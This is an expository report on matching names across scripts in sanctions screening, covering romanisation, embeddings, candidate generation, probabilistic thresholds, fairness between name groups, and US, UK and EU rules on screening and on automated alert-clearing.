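Letter-based methods can't compare Щербаков with Shcherbakov directly, because the two strings have no characters in common. The simplest solution is to romanise everything first. This works best if both names were converted using the same table and the original script records most of the sounds, so it suits Russian better than Arabic or Chinese.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested romanisation followed by Jaro-Winkler on names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The task was to find the English version of each name among 10,000 English names, which included close alphabetical neighbours of the right answers. The method found 30% of the right names, and 45% of the matches it reported were correct. Part of the problem was that the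 names differed in more than script. One Russian entry gives the surname first and includes a patronymic, while the English one is "Vil Mirimanov". Organisations often have translated names, which no romanisation table can produce.

Edit distance did much better in Gadd's test on place names from medieval Hebrew and Arabic texts, where it ranked the right place first for 82% of the names after romanisation. Hebrew and Arabic are related, and the names kept most of their sounds, so this result is closer to a best case than to what a bank with customers worldwide should expect.

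Comparing names in their original script avoids conversion. Two records with عبد الرحمن match exactly, whatever Latin spellings their owners use. OpenSanctions uses this method for scripts that lose too much in conversion. But the method only helps if the bank has recorded the name in its original script, and many banks store only the Latin version.

The remaining approach is to gather known variants in advance and treat them as one name. OpenSanctions has collected 1.16 million spellings of more than 161,000 given and family names, mostly from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Its entry for Abd al-Karim includes "abdul karim", the Turkish "abdülkerim", the Russian "абд аль-карим", the Chinese "阿卜杜勒·卡里姆", and Arabic versions with both the Arabic and the Persian letters for k and y. A table like this can also link Zhang with Teo, which score 0 on edit similarity.

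The table only matches spellings that somebody has already recorded. The Abd al-Karim entry doesn't include Abdelkrim, a common form in Morocco and Algeria. Edit distance would help here, because Abdelkrim is one letter away from "abdelkarim". Using the table and edit distance together is less reliable when a name is both missing from the table and in another script. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* warns that fuzzy comparison between writing systems produces more errors, particularly for Arabic, Persian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and many Indian scripts.

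### Names as points

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a name as a point in a space with many dimensions. A neural network learns to place similar names close together, so it can place Щербаков near Shcherbakov without anyone romanising the Cyrillic first. Software usually compares two names by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. What counts as similar depends on the training. Some embeddings group names by sound, and general-purpose ones also group them by meaning, so they can connect an organisation with its translated name.

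Gadd built Symphonym, an embedding based on sound, to match place names in 36 writing systems. Training began with a "teacher" network. Other software converted place names into phonetic symbols and described each sound with 24 features, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes it. The b in Berlin therefore has the same features in English, Russian and Arabic. The teacher learned from sets of three names: an anchor, a name that should be close to it and one that should be far away. Its penalty for each set was

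max(0, distance to the close name − distance to the far name + 0.3),

which is zero once the far name is at least 0.3 further away than the close one. A "student" network then learned to produce the same points from letters alone, so the finished system doesn't need phonetic transcriptions. In the last stage, Gadd trained the student to separate similar names of different places.

Symphonym ranked the right place first for 89% of the 137 medieval Hebrew and Arabic names, compared with 82% for romanisation and edit distance. Edit distance was slightly better at putting the right place in the top ten, at 99% to 98%. In a larger test across scripts, with 21 candidates per name, Symphonym ranked the right one first 96% of the time and the letter-based methods about 6%. Those methods were barely better than chance because they were comparing strings with no letters in common, and romanising the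 names first would have narrowed the gap. Within the Latin script, Jaro-Winkler did better than Symphonym, at 90% to 85%.

Two faults in an earlier version show how hard it is to check an embedding. An incorrect language label gave Chinese place names Japanese pronunciations. The same error would make the surname 張 "chō" instead of "zhang". Gadd first attributed the resulting scores to a real difference between the languages. The network had also learned very little about letter order, so 70% of random anagrams passed the similarity threshold, compared with 84% of true variants. Adding anagrams to the training data as examples of different names reduced the share of anagrams that passed to 5%.

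There is less evidence on personal names. A project on London customs accounts from 1380 to 1560 used the earlier version on about 48,000 forms of people's names. It found the embedding good at suggesting candidates but poor at deciding between them, and used letter-based scores and human review for the final ranking. For three months, a programming error also fed the network the wrong characters, turning "william" into a string of letters from the Indian script Telugu. Nobody noticed because the error still turned similar names into similar strings, which the network placed close together.

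Dasanaike's EnsembleLink combines embeddings with older methods. For each name, it picks 30 candidates using a general-purpose embedding and another 30 using letter sequences. It then scores the candidates in four ways: with the embedding, with models that take both names as input together, and with two letter-based measures. A scoring method gets more weight if its first choice often agrees with the most common choice. In the six-language test, EnsembleLink found 70% of the right English names, more than twice the share found by romanisation and Jaro-Winkler, and 85% of its reported matches were correct.

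These figures combine people, organisations and places. The names come from Wikidata, so many of them probably appear in the text the models were trained on, and an obscure listed person may be harder to find. EnsembleLink also often failed to reject names that had no match. When Dasanaike removed the correct match for a fifth of the names, it still linked 34% of those names to a wrong one. Almost no customers in sanctions screening have a true match, so an error rate like this would overwhelm reviewers with false alerts.

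### Candidate generation

Candidate generation limits the recall of the whole system, which is the share of true matches that become candidates multiplied by the share of those that the scorer accepts. If 90% of true matches become candidates and the scorer accepts 95% of those, recall is about 86%, and even a perfect scorer couldn't raise it above 90%.

One method is to look up names by a key, such as the first letter or a phonetic code. GOLDPoint Systems' *ofac algorithm* describes a report that searches OFAC's list for words with the same Soundex codes as the customer's name, then divides the number found by the number of codes in the list entry. A customer named Abdurrahman Hayri has the codes A136 and H600. The search would miss the listed spelling Abdulrahman Khairi, whose codes are A134 and K600, even though the two names have a Jaro-Winkler score of 93. It would also miss Abd al-Rahman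 Khayri, because none of the words in that spelling has either of the customer's codes.

Another method indexes names by short letter sequences. In groups of three, Hayri consists of hay, ayr and yri. All three are also in Khayri, but none is in Khairi, which consists of kha, hai, air and iri. A search for Hayri by surname alone would therefore find the listed spelling Khayri but miss the other, Khairi. Searching by full name would help, because Abdurrahman and Abdulrahman share several sequences, but thousands of other men's names contain them too. Shorter sequences would find more variants but produce more unrelated candidates.

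Embeddings can find candidates that share no letters with the customer's name. The software retrieves the points nearest to that name, up to some limit, often with an approximate search that checks only part of the collection to save time. Gadd searched for 4,843 place names in a collection of about a million and kept the nearest 200 results for each. Those results included fewer than half of the right answers, and only 45% for names in different scripts. One reason may be that near-duplicates crowd out other names. Gadd's full index has 69 versions of London with nearly identical points, which can fill much of the list. The many spellings of Mohammed could do the same in a sanctions search.

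Combining the embedding with letter-sequence matching finds more right answers than the embedding alone. In Dasanaike's validation tests on the six-language names, the embedding's top 30 candidates included the right answer 89% of the time, and its top 60 included it 91% of the time. Taking 30 candidates from each method raised this to 93%, because letter-sequence matching found names that shared enough letters but that the embedding had placed too far away. In the final test, the right answer was still missing from the candidates for 1,417 of 18,000 names.

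To find such misses, a tester has to check the candidates before the software scores them. The final alerts don't show whether a missing listed name never became a candidate or scored 84 against a threshold of 85. Lowering the threshold would recover the name only in the second case.

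## Setting the threshold: missed matches against false alerts

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 20 of whom are on a sanctions list. Its screen finds 93% of the listed customers, as the letter-comparison screen did in Huyut's experiment, and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The bank gets about 19 true alerts and 20,000 false ones. About one alert in 1,100 is true, even though the screen classifies 98% of customers correctly.

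The alerts are still informative, because an alert raises the chance that a customer is listed from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,100. Listed customers are 46.5 times as likely as others to cause an alert (93% divided by 2%). The chance remains small after an alert because so few customers are listed.

### Published false-alert rates

"False positive rate" can mean two things. Statisticians usually mean the share of innocent customers that the screen flags, which is 2% at this bank. In sanctions screening, the term often means the share of alerts that are false, which is 99.9% here.

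Payment firms told the European Commission, for its 2022 impact assessment of its law on instant payments, that between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros raised sanctions alerts, and that as many as 99.8% of these alerts were false. Analysts can't check an alert in the few seconds an instant payment allows, so firms rejected the payment or sent it as an ordinary transfer.

In its factsheet, the European Commission (2022) combined the two highest figures, stating that firms reject 9.4% of these payments and that 99.8% of the rejections are wrong. The two figures may come from different firms. If both applied to one firm, about one payment in 5,300 would involve a listed person, which seems implausibly high.

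Vendors give lower figures for the share of alerts that are false. A SymphonyAI marketing guide puts it at up to 97% for sanctions alerts, and Facctum (2026) estimates 85% to 95% for name screening. The share depends on a bank's customers as well as its software. If the invented bank had 200 listed customers instead of 20, the same screen would produce one true alert in 108.

SymphonyAI also reports a trial in which its product removed 56% of false alerts and kept every true one. The second result means little without the number of true alerts. If there were only 20, a product that loses 14% of true alerts would still have about a 5% chance of keeping them all. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) introduced a public set of 756,000 labelled record pairs and reports that almost all earlier testing of sanctions matching took place inside vendors' labs. The public set makes it easier to compare matchers,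 but it can't show how many alerts a bank would get, because that depends on the bank's customers.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold finds more listed people but adds false alerts, and each further reduction usually finds fewer additional people. The table shows this for the invented bank. The row for a threshold of 85 gives the results above. The other rows are also invented, and fractions of a person are averages.

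| Threshold | Listed customers found, out of 20 | False alerts | Extra false alerts per extra listed customer found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 | 14.0 | 1,000 | |
| 90 | 17.0 | 5,000 | 1,300 |
| 85 | 18.6 | 20,000 | 9,400 |
| 80 | 19.4 | 50,000 | 37,500 |

The last column is more useful for choosing a threshold than the overall share of true alerts. At a threshold of 80, one alert in 2,600 is true, but most of the true ones score well above 80. If the bank lowers the threshold from 85 to 80, only one in 37,500 of the added alerts is true.

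### Turning agreement into a probability

A similarity score measures how alike two strings are, but not how common the name is or whether the dates of birth agree. Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) sets out a way to combine such evidence. They worked at Canada's national statistics office, where the problem was to match records of the same person across two large files.

Their method uses two probabilities for each result of a comparison, such as "the surnames agree". The first, m, is the probability of that result when the records belong to the same person. The second, u, is its probability when they belong to different people. The weight of the result is

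log₂(m/u),

so a weight of +1 doubles the odds of a match and a weight of −1 halves them. If the results are independent of one another, the weights of all the fields can simply be added together. A missing field has a weight of zero.

The sum must also include a starting weight for the base rate before it can be converted to a probability of a match, as Britain's Ministry of Justice explains in the documentation for Splink, its record-linkage software. If the invented bank compares its million customers with 10,000 listed people, 20 of the ten billion pairs are true matches. The odds of a match are therefore 1 in 500 million, which gives a starting weight of −28.9.

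Suppose the given name and surname each agree in 90% of true matches. One customer in 200 has the given name. The surname is rare in one case, where one customer in 100,000 has it, and common in the other, where one in 100 does. The full date of birth agrees in 95% of true matches and, by coincidence, in one in 20,000 pairs of different people.

| Evidence | Rare surname | Common surname |
|---|---:|---:|
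| Starting weight | −28.9 | −28.9 |
| Given name agrees | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Surname agrees | +16.5 | +6.5 |
| Date of birth agrees | +14.2 | +14.2 |
| Total weight | +9.3 | −0.7 |
| Probability of a true match | 99.8% | 38% |

Both pairs have identical names and would get a similarity score of 100, but their probabilities of being true matches differ widely. About 50 of the bank's customers have the full name with the common surname. The chance that one of them shares the listed man's date of birth by coincidence is about 1 in 400. The chance that the listed man is a customer is lower, only 1 in 500, so coincidence is the more likely explanation. With the rare surname, the bank would expect to have only 0.05 customers with that full name, so coincidence is very unlikely.

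Without a date of birth, as in many payment messages, the probability falls to 3% for the rare surname and about 1 in 31,000 for the common one. A conflicting date lowers it further, but not to zero, because clerks make mistakes and calendars differ. Some differences make a match more likely. If the day and month are swapped in 1% of true matches and in 1 in 20,000 pairs of different people, a swap multiplies the odds of a match by 200.

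Fellegi and Sunter put two thresholds on the total weight. The computer links pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between. They proved that, for chosen rates of false links and missed matches, no other rule using the same comparisons sends fewer pairs to review. They also warned that a method is of doubtful use if it leaves many pairs for review. In sanctions screening, a bank will usually want someone to check even a very strong match before it freezes an account, so the lower threshold determines most of the workload.

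The proof applies only to pairs that the software compares. Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that blocking, their term for candidate generation, automatically rejects the pairs it leaves out, which raises the rate of missed matches above the chosen level.

The sum also depends on the fields being independent, but given names and surnames often aren't. People with a particular Arabic or Chinese surname are more likely than other customers to have an Arabic or Chinese given name. If one in 20 customers with the common surname had the given name, instead of one in 200, the bank would have 500 namesakes instead of 50, and the probability would fall from 38% to 6%. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would usually still work when the fields were somewhat dependent, but accepted that the weights would no longer represent true probabilities. That inaccuracy matters less for ranking pairs than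 for deciding which ones are worth reviewing.

### When is a review worth the cost?

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for decisions like this, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability of a true match, R the cost of a review and M the cost of missing a listed person. Leaving the pair unreviewed costs p × M on average, and reviewing it costs R, assuming the reviewer always finds the right answer. The bank should therefore escalate the pair to a reviewer when

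p > R/M.

If a review costs €20 and a missed match costs €500,000, alerts are worth reviewing when at least 1 in 25,000 is a true match. In the threshold table, alerts scoring from 85 to 89 meet this cut-off, with one true match in 9,400, but those scoring from 80 to 84 don't, with only one in 37,500. The bank should therefore set its threshold at 85.

Applying the rule to individual pairs can give different results from any similarity threshold. A customer with the common name and no date of birth would go unreviewed at 1 in 31,000, despite a score of 100. A bank might find this hard to defend if the customer turned out to be listed.

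The best threshold depends heavily on the cost of a miss, which nobody knows well. If a miss costs €100,000, the cut-off is 1 in 5,000 and the best threshold in the table is 90, with 5,000 false alerts. If it costs €1 million, the best threshold is 80, with 50,000 false alerts. Penalties vary widely, and a bank may never pay one if the authorities don't discover the breach. A bank that counts only its expected penalty also leaves out whatever the listed person does with the money. A regulator may not accept a calculation that treats a breach as another business cost, because the law forbids these dealings outright.

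The simple rule also ignores the harm to innocent customers whose payments or accounts are delayed. If each false alert causes harm H, the bank should review a pair only when p × M is greater than R + (1 − p) × H. With H at €40, a low figure for someone whose rent payment is late, the cut-off for p rises to about 1 in 8,300. Alerts scoring 85 to 89 no longer meet it, so the best threshold moves from 85 to 90.

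Reviewers also make mistakes, and probably make more when nearly every alert is false. AML Analytics (2026), a company that tests screening systems, warns that too much noise lowers the quality of reviews. It also says that firms often set thresholds to suit their staffing instead of their documented tolerance for risk. There seems to be no independent study of how quickly sanctions reviewers tire, but even a small effect could matter. If reviewers recognise 98% of true matches at a threshold of 85, the bank catches 18.2 of its 20 listed customers. At 80 the screen flags more of them, but if the extra 30,000 alerts reduce the reviewers' success rate to 93%, the bank catches only 18.0 despite paying for more reviews.

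The probabilities are difficult to measure too. Reviewers can check a sample of pairs from each score range and count the true matches. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) proposes a way to choose such samples by match weight, demographic group and record ambiguity. But true matches are so rare in sanctions screening that a sample of 1,000 pairs from just below the bank's threshold would have a 97% chance of containing none, so finding none is little reassurance. Testing the system with altered spellings of listed names gives a better estimate of the share of true matches it finds, although the result depends on how the testers alter the spellings.

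### One threshold, different error rates

In Huyut's experiment, one screen found 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names and 90.5% of the Turkish romanisations of Cyrillic names. Adding a search using embeddings raised these figures to 74% and 96%. Across all the test customers, the extra search found 22 more listed people and added 1,560 alerts. A real bank has far fewer listed customers, so it would get many more extra alerts for each additional person found.

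Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, using about 850,000 voter records from North Carolina. They altered about 10% of first names and surnames, using patterns of variation from real records, and tried to link the altered records to the originals. In their hardest test, they introduced many more errors into the records of minority groups than into those of White voters. The table shows the share of true matches each method missed in that test and its overall rate of false matches.

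| | Jaro-Winkler | Jaro-Winkler with rarity weighting | Embedding of first names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White voters | 3% | 15% | 18% |
| Black voters | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Asian voters | 56% | 46% | 22% |
| Hispanic voters | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| False matches, all voters | 1.8% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Rarity weighting narrowed the gap between White and Hispanic voters from 60 percentage points to 36. About half of that reduction came from missing more White voters, and the method also missed more Black voters than before. A smaller gap between groups therefore does not show that a method serves the disadvantaged group better. The embedding, which represents features such as a name's length and its proportion of vowels, did much better for Asian and Hispanic voters but made nearly eight times as many false matches as rarity weighting.

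Lam and colleagues chose the unequal error rates to stress-test the methods, so these gaps are not estimates for real voters. When every group had the same share of altered names, the gaps were modest. Much of the inequality therefore came from poorer data, which a bank could partly fix by recording names more carefully.

In *FairNM* (2025), Liu and Frasincar collected 260,150 names from Wikipedia and found that Chinese and Korean names were shorter than others and had far fewer distinct surnames. In their tests with artificially altered names, rarity weighting improved accuracy and reduced the differences between language groups.

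### Should each script or language have its own threshold?

The cost rule can support separate thresholds for different groups of customers. Suppose 100,000 of the invented bank's customers have Arabic names, and lowering their threshold from 85 to 80 finds 0.7 more listed customers on average and adds 3,000 false alerts. That is one true match in about 4,300 extra alerts, well above the cut-off of 1 in 25,000. For the other 900,000 customers, the same change finds only 0.1 more listed customers and adds 27,000 false alerts, or about one true match in 270,000. The rule therefore supports a threshold of 80 for customers with Arabic names, but not for the whole bank. The cut-off probability is the same for both groups, but the thresholds differ because the same score corresponds to a different probability of a true match in each group.

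The drawback is that the share of innocent customers with Arabic names who are flagged rises from 2% to 5%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 2%. If each false alert causes €100 of harm, the lower threshold no longer passes the cost rule even for this group. A bank would also have to justify stopping some customers more often because of where their names come from.

Changing the threshold can't make up for a matcher that is worse at telling names apart in one script. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Same Entity, Different Script* for a language model that compared names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. Adding a constant to the model's scores, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold, raised the share of true matches it accepted from 6% to 81%, but also raised the share of non-matching pairs it accepted from 0.8% to 5%. The model still ranked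 Devanagari pairs less accurately than Latin ones.

To use separate thresholds, the bank must also know which group a name belongs to. This is fairly easy if it has stored the name in its original script. A Latin spelling is a less reliable guide. "Hayri", for example, is a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, and its owner may be a German citizen. If the software guesses the origin from the spelling, a change in spelling can move the same person to a stricter or looser threshold.

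Another option is to adjust the scores so that a given score represents the same probability of a true match in every group. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024) proposes adjusting scores by group because a matcher that looks fair at one threshold can be biased at another. According to *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024), substantial bias can reappear very close to a threshold that seemed fair. But a bank with only a handful of listed customers in a group has too few true matches to calculate the adjustment from its own alerts, so it would need test names or outside data.

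Using different ways of comparing names has a stronger case than using different thresholds, because it can reduce both missed matches and false alerts. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues tested this on candidate generation in *Alternative Name Encodings*, using the names of 771 Hong Kong students. Grouping students by the usual Hong Kong spellings, in which the surname 周 can be Chow, Chau or Chiau, brought together only 68.8% of the pairs that shared a Chinese surname. Grouping them by pinyin or by Jyutping, a standard system for Cantonese, brought together more than 95% in each case when tones were included, with similar or better precision. A bank needs the original characters to do this reliably, because the Hong Kong spelling Chiu can stand for either 趙 or 邱, which are Zhao and Qiu in pinyin.

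## What regulators require, and what their tests of live systems found

In the United States and Britain, a bank can be liable for dealing with a listed person even if it set its matching threshold carefully, weighing the cost of reviews against the risk of a miss. For example, it could be liable if a listed man opened an account because his name scored 82 and the threshold was 85. Supervisors can also act against a bank whose screening is badly designed, even if it has never had a listed customer.

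### Liability for a missed match

Civil liability under US sanctions is strict, so OFAC can penalise a firm that didn't know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a listed person. Only criminal liability requires a wilful violation. Britain introduced strict civil liability for financial sanctions in June 2022. Its enforcement body, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), now only has to show that a breach probably happened, whereas before it also had to show that the firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaking the rules. In March 2023, Mora-Silva and Dean of the accounting firm KPMG reported for the trade body UK Finance that OFSI was doubling its staff.

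EU law is more forgiving. The regulation that freezes assets over Russia's actions in Ukraine, for example, excludes liability for anyone who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were infringing it. A bank might therefore escape liability for missing a very unusual spelling. It would have a much weaker case if its software had raised an alert and an analyst or agent had wrongly cleared it, because the bank would have had the evidence.

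Although liability is strict, the size of the penalty varies. OFAC considers the quality of a firm's compliance programme and starts from a lower figure if the firm reports the violation itself. Careful calibration can therefore reduce a penalty without removing the liability, as some of the penalty notices in the next section show.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards behind many of these national laws. It calls on countries to freeze without delay the assets of people listed for terrorism (Recommendation 6) or under the UN's measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction (Recommendation 7). The FATF encourages a "risk-based approach" to most anti-money-laundering work, in which firms put more effort into riskier customers. But its interpretive notes describe the duties under Recommendation 7 as strict requirements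 that are not risk-based.

A firm can use risk to decide how to look for listed people, but not whether to freeze their assets. A small lender with only local customers can reasonably buy simpler software than a bank that handles payments from forty countries. Neither can keep a listed customer, however small the account or harmless the customer seems. For the same reason, a bank under strict liability cannot use the cost rule in the previous section as a defence if a listed person scores just below the threshold.

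### Rules and guidance on matching names

Some texts on name matching are law, and others are only advice. The main ones are New York's Part 504, OFAC's FAQs, two sets of guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), standards from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), and the Wolfsberg Group's screening guidance.

| Text | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Part 504 | Banks and money transmitters regulated by New York | Binding |
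| AMLA's standards | Firms subject to EU anti-money-laundering law | Binding once the European Commission adopts them |
| EBA's guidelines | Financial institutions in the EU | Firms must make every effort to comply |
| OFAC's answers | Anyone subject to US sanctions | Guidance on how OFAC applies the law |
| Wolfsberg guidance | Mainly large banks | Voluntary industry standard |

Part 504, a regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, has the most detailed binding requirements. A firm must have a filtering programme that is "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits. It must test the programme from end to end, before and after introducing it, and where relevant the tests must cover the input data, matching logic, threshold settings and results. The firm must also keep checking whether the logic and thresholds suit its risks, and its board or a senior officer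 must certify compliance each year. Part 504 mentions fuzzy logic and "culture-based name conventions" as possible tools, but it doesn't require any particular technology or set a minimum recall.

OFAC doesn't require any particular kind of screening either. Its advice is mostly about what to do with an alert. After checking which list caused the alert, the analyst should check that both names belong to the same kind of thing, because a person can't match a ship. OFAC has long advised that there is no valid match if only one of two or more names agrees, such as the surname. This rule removes many false alerts, but it is risky for names from other scripts. An analyst who didn't know that Hayri and Khairi are the same surname could decide that Abdurrahman Hayri and Abdulrahman Khairi agree on one name at most, and clear the alert before looking at the dates of birth.

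In its 2019 compliance framework, OFAC lists faulty screening software among the common causes of violations. Its examples include software that failed to recognise alternative spellings such as "Habana" for Havana and "Soudan" for Sudan. OFAC considers this especially serious for firms that do business where people commonly use those spellings. By the same reasoning, a bank in Istanbul should recognise the usual Turkish spelling of an Arabic name.

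OFAC generally doesn't expect firms to screen for weak aliases, such as nicknames. If a firm processes a prohibited payment that mentions a listed person only by a weak alias, OFAC says it will generally not impose a civil penalty, provided that the firm had no other reason to know the payment was prohibited and has a rigorous compliance programme. A firm can therefore leave weak aliases out of candidate generation, but it should still show them to the reviewer.

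In the EU, the EBA issued two sets of guidelines on sanctions in 2024. EBA/GL/2024/14 covers governance and risk assessments at financial institutions in general. EBA/GL/2024/15 covers screening by payment firms and crypto-asset providers, including how they choose the data to screen and how they calibrate and test their systems. Both have applied since 30 December 2025. On 31 December 2025, the EBA handed its anti-money-laundering work to AMLA (HSF Kramer, 2026). According to AMLA, some EBA guidelines will continue to apply until AMLA replaces them with its own instruments on the same subjects.

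AMLA's rules will go further because technical standards are legally binding, as Mondaq explains. In the February 2026 consultation draft, AMLA's *Article 29 Screening of customers and beneficial owners* (2026) requires firms to check customers, their beneficial owners and the people or entities that control them. That would cover the company that the Latvian firm described earlier had failed to screen, which sat between a customer and its ultimate owner. A firm needs to check someone acting on a customer's behalf only if it suspects an attempt to evade sanctions.

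AMLA's *Article 30 Screening requirements* (2026) requires firms to screen all of a person's names and surnames "in the original and/or transliteration", along with any aliases. Firms must screen again when a sanctions list changes or a customer's details, such as their name or nationality, change significantly. Manual checks are acceptable only if they are proportionate to the firm's size and business. When a name matches, the firm must compare the match with everything it knows about the customer and, if still in doubt, consult other sources such as public registers.

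The "and/or" in the requirement on scripts lets a bank that has only a Latin spelling comply by screening that spelling, even though the Chinese or Arabic original would let it match the name far more reliably. The draft article also sets no similarity threshold and doesn't mention fuzzy matching. A firm could buy an exact-match tool and argue that it had screened every name, although it would then struggle to show that it could detect listed people. AMLA took comments until 8 May and published its final report, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026), on 30 September. The wording could still change before the European Commission adopts the standards.

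The Wolfsberg Group's guidance has no legal force, but banks can use it as evidence of normal practice. It treats screening as one control among several and allows for each bank tuning its matching to its own risks. The guidance is a reasonable description of how large banks work, but because banks wrote it, it is weaker evidence of how many missed matches a regulator should tolerate.

### Rules on automated decisions

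The most direct rule on AI in customer checks is the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). It is part of Regulation 2024/1624, which will apply from 10 July 2027, according to Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. Article 76(5) lets firms make decisions using automated processes or AI systems, subject to three conditions:

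- The system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. They include entering, refusing or maintaining a business relationship, carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer, and increasing or reducing the checks on a customer.
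- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

The first condition matters for an agent that searches the web. In its draft, AMLA tells firms to consult public sources when unsure about a match, so searching a company register would probably count as due diligence. It is less clear that an agent could use other material it found online about someone with the same name.

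The right to an explanation protects customers from false alerts, but it doesn't help catch missed matches, because a listed person whom an agent has wrongly cleared has no reason to complain. Only the second condition applies to both kinds of error.

Article 76 supplements the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score for a lender could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A bank therefore can't assume that an agent's output is only advice just because an employee gives final approval.

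The EU's AI Act probably adds few requirements for name screening. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III's list of these includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and doesn't mention sanctions screening by private firms. A matcher or an alert-clearing agent is therefore unlikely to be high-risk unless the bank also uses it for a listed purpose, such as credit scoring. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

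In the United States, guidance on model risk covers how banks should validate and monitor their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, addresses it in Bulletin 2026-13. How far this guidance applies to generative AI matters less for a bank regulated by New York, because Part 504 covers any tool in the bank's filtering programme. If an AI agent clears alerts in that programme, the bank has to test the agent as part of it. Strict liability also applies whether a person, a formula or a language model made the mistake.

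### Is clearing an alert a decision?

Article 76(5) doesn't mention alerts, so its effect on an agent depends on what happens after the agent clears one.

The clearest case is a new applicant. If the agent clears the only alert and the software then opens the account, the bank has entered a business relationship without human intervention, which Article 76(5) doesn't allow. If an employee approves the account after the agent has cleared the alert, the bank has a better argument that it complied. But that approval is hardly meaningful if the file contains only "no sanctions match" and leaves out the similar name, the missing date of birth and the agent's reasons.

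Rescreening an existing customer is harder to classify. Clearing an alert leaves the account unchanged, so a bank could say it hasn't decided anything. But the regulation also covers decisions to "maintain" a relationship, and a bank that concludes it may keep a customer has arguably made such a decision. This second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a wrong answer has the same consequences for an existing customer as for a new one.

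Article 76(5)'s list of decisions doesn't seem to cover payments by existing customers, because the regulation uses "occasional transaction" for a transaction outside a business relationship. An agent's decision to release a regular customer's payment would therefore fall outside the list, even if the payment goes to a sanctioned person at another bank. Sanctions law still applies to the payment.

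An agent's escalation can also be covered if it automatically leads to more extensive checks on the customer, because the bank has then increased its due diligence, which is on the list. Simply passing the alert to a level-2 investigator probably isn't covered.

One objection to any broad reading is that ordinary matching software already clears nearly every customer without human involvement, because it raises no alert on anyone who scores below the threshold. If a person must review every alert that an agent clears, it is hard to explain why nobody need review a customer who scored 84 against a threshold of 85. People do choose and test the threshold, so human judgement enters earlier, but a bank could say the same about an agent it had tested thoroughly. An alert, however, gives the bank specific evidence about a specific customer, which makes individual review easier to justify.

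AMLA may settle some of this in its guidelines on monitoring customers, which it was still drafting in 2026. The Dutch campaign group Privacy First (2026) responded to a draft with a section on automated and semi-automated processes, and warned that the EU must not become "a financial surveillance state". Until the guidance is clearer, a cautious bank would treat clearing an alert on an applicant or customer as part of a covered decision. Having a person approve each clearance satisfies the rule only if that person can realistically disagree, a problem discussed in a later section.

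### How supervisors test screening

Under rules such as Part 504, firms test their own systems. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also tests firms' systems itself. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) describes a tool it developed that uses test data to measure how well firms identify listed people and organisations. OFSI supplied the data, according to A&O Shearman's *Future approach to enforcement*, and the names come from OFSI's list, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of an FCA speech.

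The FCA sent the data to firms, which ran it through their own systems. Pritchard (2023), an FCA executive director, explained in *Calibrating controls to build confident markets* that the FCA then chose firms to visit from those that had missed names it expected them to find. Pritchard also said the regulator had carried out 352 proactive sanctions assessments in the previous financial year, nearly four times as many as the year before. The 2023 review covers more than 90 firms, including banks, insurers, wealth managers and payment companies.

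This method can reveal missed matches, unlike an inspection of a firm's case files. But the FCA visited firms that had done badly, so its examples of poor practice don't show how common each problem is in the industry.

Mora-Silva and Dean also warned against taking the results at face value. They wrote that in KPMG's work for clients, low scores usually had to do with how the firm had run the test, and many apparent misses were within the firm's accepted level of risk. For instance, a test file might put names in a different field from the one the live system reads. KPMG has an interest here, since the article recommends that firms hire outside experts to test their systems and explain the results. Under strict liability, a firm is also still liable for a miss involving a real customer, even if it accepted that risk in advance.

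In 2021 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) inspected how selected firms screened names, instead of using a common set of test names, and it published its findings in April 2022. The firms were small and mid-sized, according to Plenitude's *New Paper on FIs Name Screening Approach Outlined by MAS*, and most were banks, merchant banks and finance companies, according to Waystone's *MAS paper on strengthening AML/CFT name screening practices*. The large international banks in Singapore may have had different problems. Inspections like these can explain why a control failed, but they can't produce an error rate.

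### How many listed names did firms find?

The FCA's 2023 review, which gives no percentages, found that most firms had some form of fuzzy matching. Some had set it so loosely that false alerts overwhelmed their staff, and others so tightly that it missed listed people whose names were written slightly differently. Some systems raised no alert for certain names on OFSI's list, and some firms couldn't give a reasonable explanation.

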